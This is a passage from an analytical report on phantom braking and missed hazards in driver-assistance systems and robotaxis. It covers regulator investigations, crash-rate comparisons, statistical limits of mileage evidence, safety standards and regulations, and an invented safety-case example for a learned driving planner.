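| Honda Insight and Passport, emergency braking | 475 | 3 | 2 | Upgraded January 2025, no known recall |
| Daimler trucks, emergency braking | 347 | 24 | 13 | Upgraded October 2025 |
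| Cruise driverless cars | 7,632 hard-braking events, needed or not | 10 | 4 | Recall August 2024 |
| Zoox self-driving cars | 4 | 4 | 3 | Recall March 2025 |

These counts can't be turned into rates. Many of the reports are drivers' allegations, and people are more likely to complain after a crash than after an incident that only frightened them. The crash and injury counts for the Honda CR-V and Accord also come from a wider set of reports than the 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash.

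NHTSA began its Tesla investigation in February 2022 with 354 complaints (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). By May it had 758, according to its letter to the company (NHTSA, 2022). NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case on 29 June 2026, gives a final count of 1,182 complaints to the agency. Including Tesla's own records gives a larger total, most of which comes from those records. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. They usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator.

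Many of the drivers were driving in sunshine with shadows on the road. Human drivers ignore shadows and a camera-based system might not, but NHTSA lists shadows as a circumstance that drivers mentioned and doesn't identify them as the cause. It also found that some of Tesla's data was consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The shadows and the switch may be connected, since radar could have helped to show that a dark patch on the road wasn't an obstacle.

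Tesla began giving customers an end-to-end version of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) in early 2024, and NHTSA counted only 67 incidents from then on, so the complaints are mainly about older software. The decline isn't good evidence that end-to-end driving solved the problem, because Tesla had already released two updates aimed at it in early 2022 and complaints tended to rise with news coverage. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect.

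Honda's cases concern automatic emergency braking, a separate function that should act only when a collision is imminent. It detects obstacles with a camera and radar, without a learned planner. NHTSA opened the CR-V and Accord investigation in 2022 with 278 complaints and 6 reported crashes, some involving large changes in speed, and upgraded it on 15 April 2024 (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2024). Honda said some customers might not have understood the system's limitations, while many owners said dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or had called it normal. On 17 January 2025, NHTSA upgraded a second investigation, which covers about 295,000 Insight and Passport cars (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025).

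Public documents don't make clear whether either Honda investigation is still open. Honda won a class action over the same braking system in 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord*. The company had argued that an imperfect system isn't necessarily legally defective, so the verdict doesn't mean that the needless braking never happened.

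The clearest examples involving ordinary roadside objects come from trucks. Some drivers of Daimler's Freightliner Cascadia told NHTSA that it braked as they approached bridges and overhead signs, Trucking Dive reports. The braking ranged from a brief touch to a complete stop in the travel lane, according to NHTSA. Daimler says that the vast majority of cases were very short and slowed the truck by about 5 mph. But NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) lists 24 crashes, including one report of a death. Trucks of the same model and age with another supplier's braking system had a much lower claim rate, which suggests that the braking system is at fault, not the roads or the drivers. Radar often measures height poorly, so a bridge can register as an obstacle on the road. This is a likely explanation, but NHTSA hasn't announced a cause.

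### Driverless cars that braked too hard

Cruise, a former robotaxi company owned by General Motors, gave NHTSA data on 7,632 hard-braking events. The agency selected the events by measures such as deceleration, regardless of whether the braking was appropriate. It found that Cruise's cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

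NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) quotes the causes Cruise gave in its recall. The software could mispredict the path of a vehicle close behind, lose sensor precision because that vehicle was so near, or respond wrongly to a perceived risk ahead. The last cause is the closest match to a planner that responds to a harmless object, but the report doesn't break down the ten crashes by cause or list the objects involved. Cruise fixed the problem with changes to perception, prediction and planning, which suggests a system with separate modules. Cruise accepted the recall but disagreed that it was necessary, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

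The Zoox case is better documented. On 24 April 2024, a Zoox test car in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the car. Both accounts come from Zoox, which argued that neither problem was a defect because such situations were rare and the harm was slight. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions, three of them with injuries, partly to the cars' hard braking.

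The cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk when the Zoox car's light turned green, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025). A careful driver would watch that cyclist and might set off more slowly. The car's mistake was braking too much. Zoox didn't say in its recall papers whether the planner was learned, so this isn't evidence about end-to-end models either.

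### How needless braking becomes a collision

Suppose two vehicles are travelling at the same speed. The front one brakes at a rate $a$, loses an amount of speed $\Delta v$, and then continues at its new speed. The driver behind takes $r$ seconds to react and then brakes at a rate $b$ until the speeds match. If $b$ is no greater than $a$, the gap between them shrinks by

$$L = \Delta v\,r + \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{b}-\frac{1}{a}\right)$$

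and they collide if $L$ is larger than the gap they started with. When both brake equally hard, the second term is zero and only the lost speed and the reaction time matter.

| Speed lost by the front car | Gap used, 1 s reaction | Gap used, 1.5 s reaction | Gap used, 2 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (4.5 m/s) | 4.5 m | 6.7 m | 8.9 m |
| 20 mph (8.9 m/s) | 8.9 m | 13.4 m | 17.9 m |
| All of it, from 67 mph (30 m/s) | 30 m | 45 m | 60 m |

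At 30 m/s, a driver following one second behind has a gap of 30 m. If the car in front suddenly slows by 20 mph and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by less than half in that time, so only a driver following very closely would hit the car in front. This is consistent with the Tesla investigation, which involved thousands of complaints and no crashes.

A full stop needs a 45 m gap, so the same driver would crash. If both vehicles brake at 6 m/s², they collide about four seconds after the front car starts braking, with the car behind going 9 m/s (32 km/h) faster. If the vehicle behind is a heavy lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s², the second term adds another 37.5 m to the gap it needs.

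Unnecessary braking can be dangerous even at low speeds. Suppose a robotaxi pulling away from a green light has reached 5 m/s, and a motorcyclist 5 m behind is travelling at 8 m/s. If the car then brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in about 2 m. The motorcyclist reaches it in 0.9 seconds and, with a reaction time of one second, hits it at 29 km/h before being able to brake.

The average responses in the Alpamayo 1 experiment are tiny by comparison. Erasing a person made an average difference of about 0.06 m/s², which, if steady, would add up to 0.4 m/s over the 6.4-second plan and shorten a following driver's gap by about 0.6 m. The largest shift in that study was 7.8 m, for an erased car. If it was all steady braking, it would correspond to about 1.1 m/s² and a loss of 7 m/s (16 mph), which is within the range that Tesla owners complained about, though spread over more time. That car may have been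 a good reason to brake. Still, rare large responses matter much more for safety than the average, and a study needs many erasures to estimate how often they happen.

### Two cars stopped on the freeway

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes the most serious recent cases, two crashes in October 2025 that each killed the driver of a Tesla Model 3. On 6 October, one car stopped in the centre lane of a Florida interstate at night, and a lorry knocked it into a second lorry. On 31 October, the other stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m., and a pickup ran into the back of it.

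Manufacturers must report crashes in which a driver-assistance system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. In the Mesa filing, Tesla marked the system "Verified Engaged" and reported a speed of 0 mph, clear weather and no unusual road conditions (Lambert, 2026, *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*). Tesla had the crash description and software version blacked out in both reports as confidential business information.

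Phantom braking to a complete stop is only one possible explanation, because these systems can also stop a car when the driver no longer responds to warnings, for example after falling asleep or becoming ill. Without the software version, we can't tell whether an end-to-end model was in control, because "driver assistance" covers both FSD and Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes further cases in the same redacted records.

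### Fewer false alarms, more missed hazards

A car can also ignore something that any driver would heed. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Model 3 with driver assistance engaged ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, killing an 82-year-old. In August 2026 a driver using version 14.3.7 of FSD, which is end-to-end, said that the car failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). Zoox acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that on 20 June 2026 one of its vehicles, which was empty, drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke before it braked.

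Making a car less responsive to harmless objects can make this kind of error more common. In an invented example, a fleet's software detects 10,000 stationary objects ahead on motorways. Ten are stopped cars in the lane, and the rest are bridges, signs and shadows. The software gives each object a danger score between 0 and 1 and brakes if the score is above a threshold.

| Threshold | Needless braking events | Stopped cars missed |
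|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 |

Even at the lowest threshold, only 2% of the harmless objects cause braking. But there are so many of them that the car brakes needlessly 20 times for every stopped car it encounters. Customers will complain, and the developer will be tempted to raise the threshold.

Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to respond to any reported stationary object when the car approaches at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more, because the system might falsely detect stationary objects at long range, according to NHTSA. The agency found this while investigating BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, after two cars hit stationary vehicles on highways at night. NHTSA confirmed that BlueCruise was on in both cases. The crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killed three people, IoT World Today reports. By June 2025 the agency knew of four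 frontal collisions, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025). It hasn't established that the 62 mph rule caused any of them, and it also names poor lighting as a limitation.

An end-to-end planner may have no such threshold for an engineer to adjust, but training it to brake less often, or masking objects that an audit has flagged, can have the same effect. To reduce both phantom braking and missed obstacles, the developer has to make the model better at telling a stopped car from a bridge. A fall in phantom braking is therefore an improvement only if the car still stops for real obstacles.

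### What the crash records leave out

No public report traces a crash to an identified spurious dependency inside a driving model. The Daimler drivers who mentioned bridges come closest to naming the irrelevant object, but the Daimler system isn't a learned planner, and braking near a bridge doesn't prove that the truck braked because of it.

This is weak evidence that such crashes don't happen, because the records are poorly suited to finding them. A driver who reports that the road was clear may have missed something. A crash report can show that the system was on and how fast the car was going without showing what the planner responded to. If a car brakes for a mailbox and nobody hits the car, there may be no report.

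First accounts of a crash can also be wrong. In June 2026 a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but federal investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*).

To establish a spurious dependency, investigators would need the camera recordings, the car's speed and route inputs, and the exact software version. They could then run an object removal test on the seconds before the braking, with reruns and control edits to set the noise floor. If removing a shadow or a sign stopped the car from braking, they would have good evidence of the cause. Tesla has told NHTSA that it holds the event-data recorder and telematics from the Mesa crash, so at least some of the data for this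 test may already exist.

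## What must a developer show before such a planner can be trusted?

Public records don't link any crash to a spurious dependency inside a learned planner, and people can draw opposite conclusions from that. Supporters of outcome-based assurance would judge a planner by its crash record and accept whatever dependencies it has if it crashes less often than people do. Supporters of mechanism-based assurance object that a crash record covers only the roads, conditions and software that produced it. They also want evidence of what the planner depends on, because an unexplained dependency may cause problems when its cue changes.

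### The case for counting crashes

A learner who slows slightly beside mailboxes will pass a driving test if they otherwise drive safely, and licensing authorities don't ask human drivers to explain every time they brake. The people around a car care whether it hits them, and crashes per mile measure that far more directly than how much the planner's output changes when someone erases a bollard from its input.

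Waiting for explanations can also cause harm. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation modelling study that compared releasing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than people with waiting years for much safer ones. In the model, early release prevented more harm.

Most of the evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo's fleet. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, compared the fleet with human drivers in the same cities. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes to NHTSA, so the researchers read each report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's own published comparison covers more miles.

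| Comparison | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (Teoh and colleagues) | About 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Injury crashes, 2021–2024 (Teoh and colleagues) | About 50 million | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Fatal crashes, 2021–2024 (Teoh and colleagues) | About 50 million | 0 | 0.02 | Too few miles to tell |
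| Injury crashes, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Crashes with serious injury or death, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 271.3 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles by the company's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports similar results from insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

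If Waymo's cars often braked for irrelevant objects, other vehicles should hit them from behind more often than they hit human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues counted 13 such two-vehicle crashes, 40% fewer per mile than for human drivers, although with so few crashes the true figure could be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher. In Waymo's longer record, 88 front-to-rear collisions caused injuries, compared with the 169 Waymo would expect from human drivers. This count includes collisions in which the Waymo car hit the other vehicle.

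The reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes (48%) is much smaller than the reduction in collisions at intersections (96%). A car can't control how closely others follow it, so we'd expect a smaller reduction even if it never braked needlessly, though some needless braking would also fit the figures. Either way, the overall result is better than human driving.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares types of crash instead of crash rates, which allowed Jang to include every driverless operator in the US. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were hit. For human drivers the ratio is 1. Jang warns that abrupt braking could lower this ratio by increasing how often the car is hit. The mileage-based figures are therefore better evidence on needless braking.

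### How solid the comparison is

How much safer Waymo's cars look than human drivers depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, but that raises the rate only by a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from location. Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used a wider region that includes Oakland. Waymo's own rate in the city, 0.67, is about half the lower human figure.

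Many driverless cars are also empty when they crash, so fewer people are there to be hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes cause injury. Empty cars can't explain the whole benefit, because crashes in which an airbag went off were also 82% less common for Waymo, and airbags deploy in empty cars too.

The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer crashes than this group doesn't by itself make a car safe. But the comparisons, which use different methods, all favour Waymo by a wide margin, so it would be hard to argue that its cars are more dangerous than human drivers on the streets they cover.

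Waymo's crash figures are weaker evidence for end-to-end planners because they describe the whole system. Its cars also rely on hand-coded rules and maps, and they can contact a remote human for help in unusual situations. Waymo's safety page doesn't report results for the learned parts separately.

Companies that rely more heavily on end-to-end learning have no comparable record. Wayve's London robotaxis still carry a human, and Tesla's driverless Cybercabs began taking paying customers only in September 2026. Waymo is the only company that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

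### What no crashes in n miles can show

If crashes of some kind happen at random at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is

$$P(0) = e^{-rn}$$

If events occur independently at an average rate of $r$ per mile, the probability of seeing none in $n$ miles falls to 5% when $rn$ is about 3. After $n$ miles without an event, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$ per mile.

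Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues examined, so their fatal crash rate was probably below 0.06 per million miles. Human drivers were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. Waymo's true rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to almost three times the human rate. A fleet with the human rate would have had a one-in-three chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. Showing that a fleet is safer on this measure would take at least 136 million miles without a fatal crash, and more if one occurred. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to judge fatalities separately.

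The miles also have to come from the conditions in which the planner will drive. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where it has driven relatively little, and none of its cities gets much snow. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has not launched, or to other companies.

Rare faults are a further problem. Suppose a certain design of parcel locker makes a planner brake hard, and a car passes one in the relevant position once in 10 million miles. A million-mile test has only about a 10% chance of including even one such event:

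$$1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 0.095$$

A fault that occurs once every 10 million miles will happen about ten times a year in a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year. To have a 95% chance of finding it before launch, the developer would need to test for 30 million miles.

Someone who judges planners by outcomes can reply that a fault this rare hardly matters. If one in 20 of these events leads to a crash, the fault adds one crash every two years across the fleet. At Waymo's current rate, a fleet driving that far would already have 67 injury crashes a year.

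The reply works only while the lockers stay rare. The crash rate from a dependency is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{crashes per mile} = \text{encounters per mile} \times \text{chance of a crash per encounter}$$

A crash record depends on how often cars met an object in the past as well as how likely each encounter was to cause a crash. If a delivery company installs the lockers all over a city, so that a car passes one every 100,000 miles, the same planner will brake needlessly 1,000 times a year and cause 50 crashes. Its earlier record no longer applies, even though the planner hasn't changed. Developers can use removal tests and simulation to help estimate the chance of a crash per encounter before the lockers become common.

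Human drivers have odd habits too, but these vary from driver to driver. A fleet's cars usually run the same software, so all of them would start braking for the lockers. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed that manufacturers should have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

Good monitoring would limit the damage, because a planner's fault can show up in its behaviour well before it shows up in crash statistics. In the example, the fleet would brake needlessly about 20 times a week and crash about once a week. A company that reviewed every hard stop might find the pattern within days, while one that counted only crashes would need months.

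### What a software update does to old evidence

Strictly speaking, miles driven by one version of a planner are evidence about that version only. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them up would leave too few for each release. Pooling is a sensible way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far, but the pooled miles are evidence about the next release only if it resembles the earlier ones.

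Collecting road evidence from scratch after each software update is often impractical. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers are in 0.21 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles. To show that it was better, a new release would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would need more than seven weeks to do that, and showing the same for fatal crashes would take 16 months. If the company updates the software every month, each release will be replaced before it has driven enough miles.

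Comparing each release with human drivers can also hide a serious decline in safety. If an update doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, the cars would still be 64% below the human benchmark. The company would have to compare the new release with the old one to notice the decline.

Retraining can change what a learned planner depends on, even when its design stays the same. For example, deleting the written reasoning shifted Alpamayo 1's plan but had almost no effect on Alpamayo 1.5's. Retraining might similarly remove a dependency on mailboxes or strengthen it.

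A developer can check whether any objects influence a new release more than the old one without driving any miles. It can collect a few thousand pairs of scenes, one with a particular object and one without it, then run both releases on every pair and look for objects whose influence has grown. If the two releases respond alike, the old release's crash record is more relevant to the new one, although the test doesn't cover scenes outside the collection.

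Although Waymo has the best record on crash outcomes, it decides whether a new release is safe enough using a set of tests with acceptance criteria rather than crash statistics. A safety case explains why this process is adequate, and crash data serve as a check after release.

For an established service on familiar roads, a driving record like Waymo's is stronger evidence of safety than any published object removal test. But a planner has no such record if it is entering a new city, has just been retrained, or comes from a company that publishes no mileage. Evidence about what the planner's decisions depend on is most useful in those cases.

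### What the standards cover

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the car is exposed to it and how well someone can control it, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains. But when a planner brakes for a mailbox, nothing has broken, and the network is behaving as it was trained to.

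ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers this kind of problem. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the standard's subject as hazards from a function that works correctly but is inadequate. Developers have to look for triggering conditions, the features of a scene that set off the unsafe behaviour. A mailbox near a clear lane would be one if it made the planner brake dangerously.

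According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), the standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are safe and whether the developer knows about them. Until someone tests the mailbox, it belongs among the unknown, unsafe scenarios, and the developer can do nothing about it. A removal test can make it a known one, which the developer can then fix or avoid.

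ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, adds requirements for the whole life of an AI component. Developers must generate artificial edge cases to find gaps in the training data and the model, and to check how far the model generalises. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* notes that the specification sets goals but does not say how to verify that they have been met. Developers could use object removal as part of that verification, but they are not required to.

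Developers can also turn a test result into a formal requirement. ISO/PAS 8800 recommends basing the AI's requirements partly on shortcomings found during operation, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). After discovering the mailbox problem, a developer might require that removing a mailbox from an otherwise clear street never changes the planned speed by more than 0.5 m/s.

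A developer using UL 4600 writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. The standard doesn't prescribe a design or test, so the quality of the case depends heavily on whether reviewers ask about the right things. A reviewer who has never heard of spurious dependencies might accept a case that doesn't mention them.

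Vision-language-action models make this harder. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) concludes that the methods in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are incomplete for language models in vehicles. One difficulty is that a carmaker may build on another company's model, so the two companies have to divide the work of showing that it is safe.

### The rules in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They require audited safety management, credible test methods, monitoring after launch and a data recorder, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The cars must also drive at least as well as a competent human.

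The rules come in two forms. One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. It wasn't yet in force in early December 2026. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object. The regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

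The other form is a global technical regulation, and each participating government decides how to put it into its own law. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as central to the regulation. The draft sets no numerical performance requirements and doesn't mandate any technology, so an end-to-end planner is as acceptable as a modular one. It requires a car to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. It also requires that the car's driving not cause a collision, which would cover needless braking that leads to one.

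The global rules have no automatic effect in the United States. Sidley reported in March 2026 that the country had no comparable federal regulation for automated driving, and that American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the differing state rules with a clearer federal framework. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but they don't have to report their mileage. The agency is seeking to extend the crash-reporting requirement, with changes, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

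The European Union has allowed driverless vehicles since 2022, but only up to 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted this limit in March, but only for automated valet parking. The new parking rules include the closest thing to an object-level test in any of these regulations. A tester places an object beside the car's path, closer than the permitted safety distance, and checks that the car detects it and reacts proportionately. If the car stops, the tester removes the object.

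That test checks whether the car fails to respond, at speeds up to 30 km/h. A test for needless responses would place a harmless object further from the path and check that the car kept driving normally. The requirement for a proportionate reaction is still useful, because a car that stopped completely for an object it could safely pass slowly might not meet it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard at the level of careful and competent human drivers, but the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can apply for permits to run driverless passenger services.

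### Where an object-level audit would fit

None of these rules appears to require an audit of how a planner responds to individual objects. A developer could still include one in a safety case, as part of the search for triggering conditions. A regulator who doubted the safety case could also request such an audit, because the draft global regulation allows authorities to ask for additional tests.

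Making such audits compulsory now would be premature because the published tests don't share a noise floor, a method of editing images or a standard for judging a response mistaken. A fixed limit on responses to roadside objects might also lead developers to train planners that ignore a child at the kerb. A more modest rule would require developers to report what they tested, how much noise they measured and which strong responses they couldn't explain.

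Audits could also help after a crash. The new UN rules require cars to record safety-relevant data, but a removal test also needs the camera images and the exact software version. Requiring that both be kept after a hard stop would make it much easier to find out whether a mailbox caused the stop.

### Running a second system beside the planner

A developer who can't explain a planner's responses might instead try to limit their effects, for example by running a classical driving stack alongside the learned one, as NVIDIA does in its production design. A simpler check would stop the car whenever the learned plan comes too close to a detected object.

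How much this helps depends on what the two systems share. Suppose each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will miss about one pedestrian in a million. But if a tenth of the errors have a common cause, such as glare in the same camera, both will miss about one in 10,000, or 100 times as many. Separate detectors can also miss the same things if developers train them on similar recordings.

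| Situation | Check that uses the planner's perception | Check with its own sensors and detector |
|---|---|---|
| The planner ignores a pedestrian that its perception detected | Can stop the car | Can stop the car |
| Perception misses a pedestrian | Approves the unsafe plan | Can stop the car |
| Perception labels a mailbox as a pedestrian in the road | Supports the needless braking | May find the lane clear |
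| Perception is correct, but the planner brakes for a mailbox | Finds no collision to prevent | Finds no collision to prevent |

In Look's experiment with UniAD, the best hand-written replacement for UniAD's planner used the same perception. It completed only 17% of the runs in which UniAD's planner had hit a car. The replacement itself may have caused some of the failures in the other runs, but a developer shouldn't assume that adding a rule-based planner will prevent most of the learned planner's crashes.

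The last row of the table matters most for irrelevant objects. A check for collisions ahead will accept a plan to brake for no reason, because a stopped car doesn't run into anything. The second system would need the power to cancel braking to prevent this, which is risky.

Suppose a fleet brakes hard 1,000 times, 950 of them for good reason, and the second system cancels 90% of the needless braking and 1% of the necessary braking. It prevents 45 needless stops, but nine or ten times it makes the car drive on towards a real hazard. If one needless stop in 50 leads to a rear-end crash, cancelling 45 of them prevents about one crash, while the mistaken cancellations could easily cause several.

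It is usually safer to let a second system add braking but not cancel it. The car is then less likely to miss a pedestrian, but it may also brake needlessly more often, because a false alarm in either system is enough to stop it.

Rules about backup systems may not help here either. A June 2026 amendment to the global regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to describe how the car responds to failures, including through redundancy and diverse systems. A planner that has learned to brake for mailboxes hasn't failed in this sense, so nothing would activate the backup.

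### A sample argument about mailboxes

In an invented example, a robotaxi company operates on city streets with speed limits of up to 30 mph (48 km/h). Its engineers erased 400 mailboxes from recorded scenes, one at a time, and used reruns and control edits to set a noise floor. In 60 scenes, erasing the mailbox made the planner drive faster by more than the noise floor. The company wants to argue that the planner is still safe to use.

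| Claim | Evidence | Gap | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner almost never brakes hard for a mailbox | No hard braking in 600 simulated passes | The true rate could be as high as 1 in 200 passes | Search 3 million recorded passes for hard braking, then erase the mailbox in each case found |
| Slight slowing doesn't endanger traffic behind | The largest loss of speed was 1 m/s | No simulation included a motorcyclist following closely | Simulate close followers at every permitted speed |
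| The slowing isn't a sensible response to something else | Reviewers found no other reason to slow in 50 of the 60 scenes | The other 10 scenes have worn crossings or hidden driveways | Add mailboxes to clear streets, and erase them near crossings |
| The next release will respond no more strongly | None | Retraining could strengthen the dependency | Run all 400 pairs on every new release |

Even after the 600 clean simulations, the $3/n$ rule means the planner might still brake hard at as many as one mailbox in 200. If a car passes one mailbox per mile, that allows up to 5,000 needless hard stops per million miles. Three million clean passes would lower the limit to one per million miles. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year records that many passes in 11 days, so the company can run this search with little effort.

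The second claim is stronger on ordinary streets. If a car slows by 1 m/s and the driver behind brakes equally hard but takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 1.5 m. That should be harmless at normal following distances, but it may not be for a motorcyclist 2 m behind.

Engineers should also write down how the argument could be wrong. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases in which such objections are called defeaters. For example, the simulator may contain only one design of mailbox, just as construction sites in CARLA all look much alike, or the image editor may have erased the mailbox's shadow in some scenes and left it in others. The company has to answer each objection with evidence or narrow its claim.

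Given the current table, the company could reasonably keep running the service on its current streets while it searches the recordings, but it has no evidence to support moving to faster roads. Suppose the search finds eight hard stops beside mailboxes, and erasing the mailbox prevents two of them. At that rate, the fleet would make about 67 needless hard stops a year. The company would then have to withdraw the first claim and either retrain the planner or show that following traffic can cope with stops that hard.
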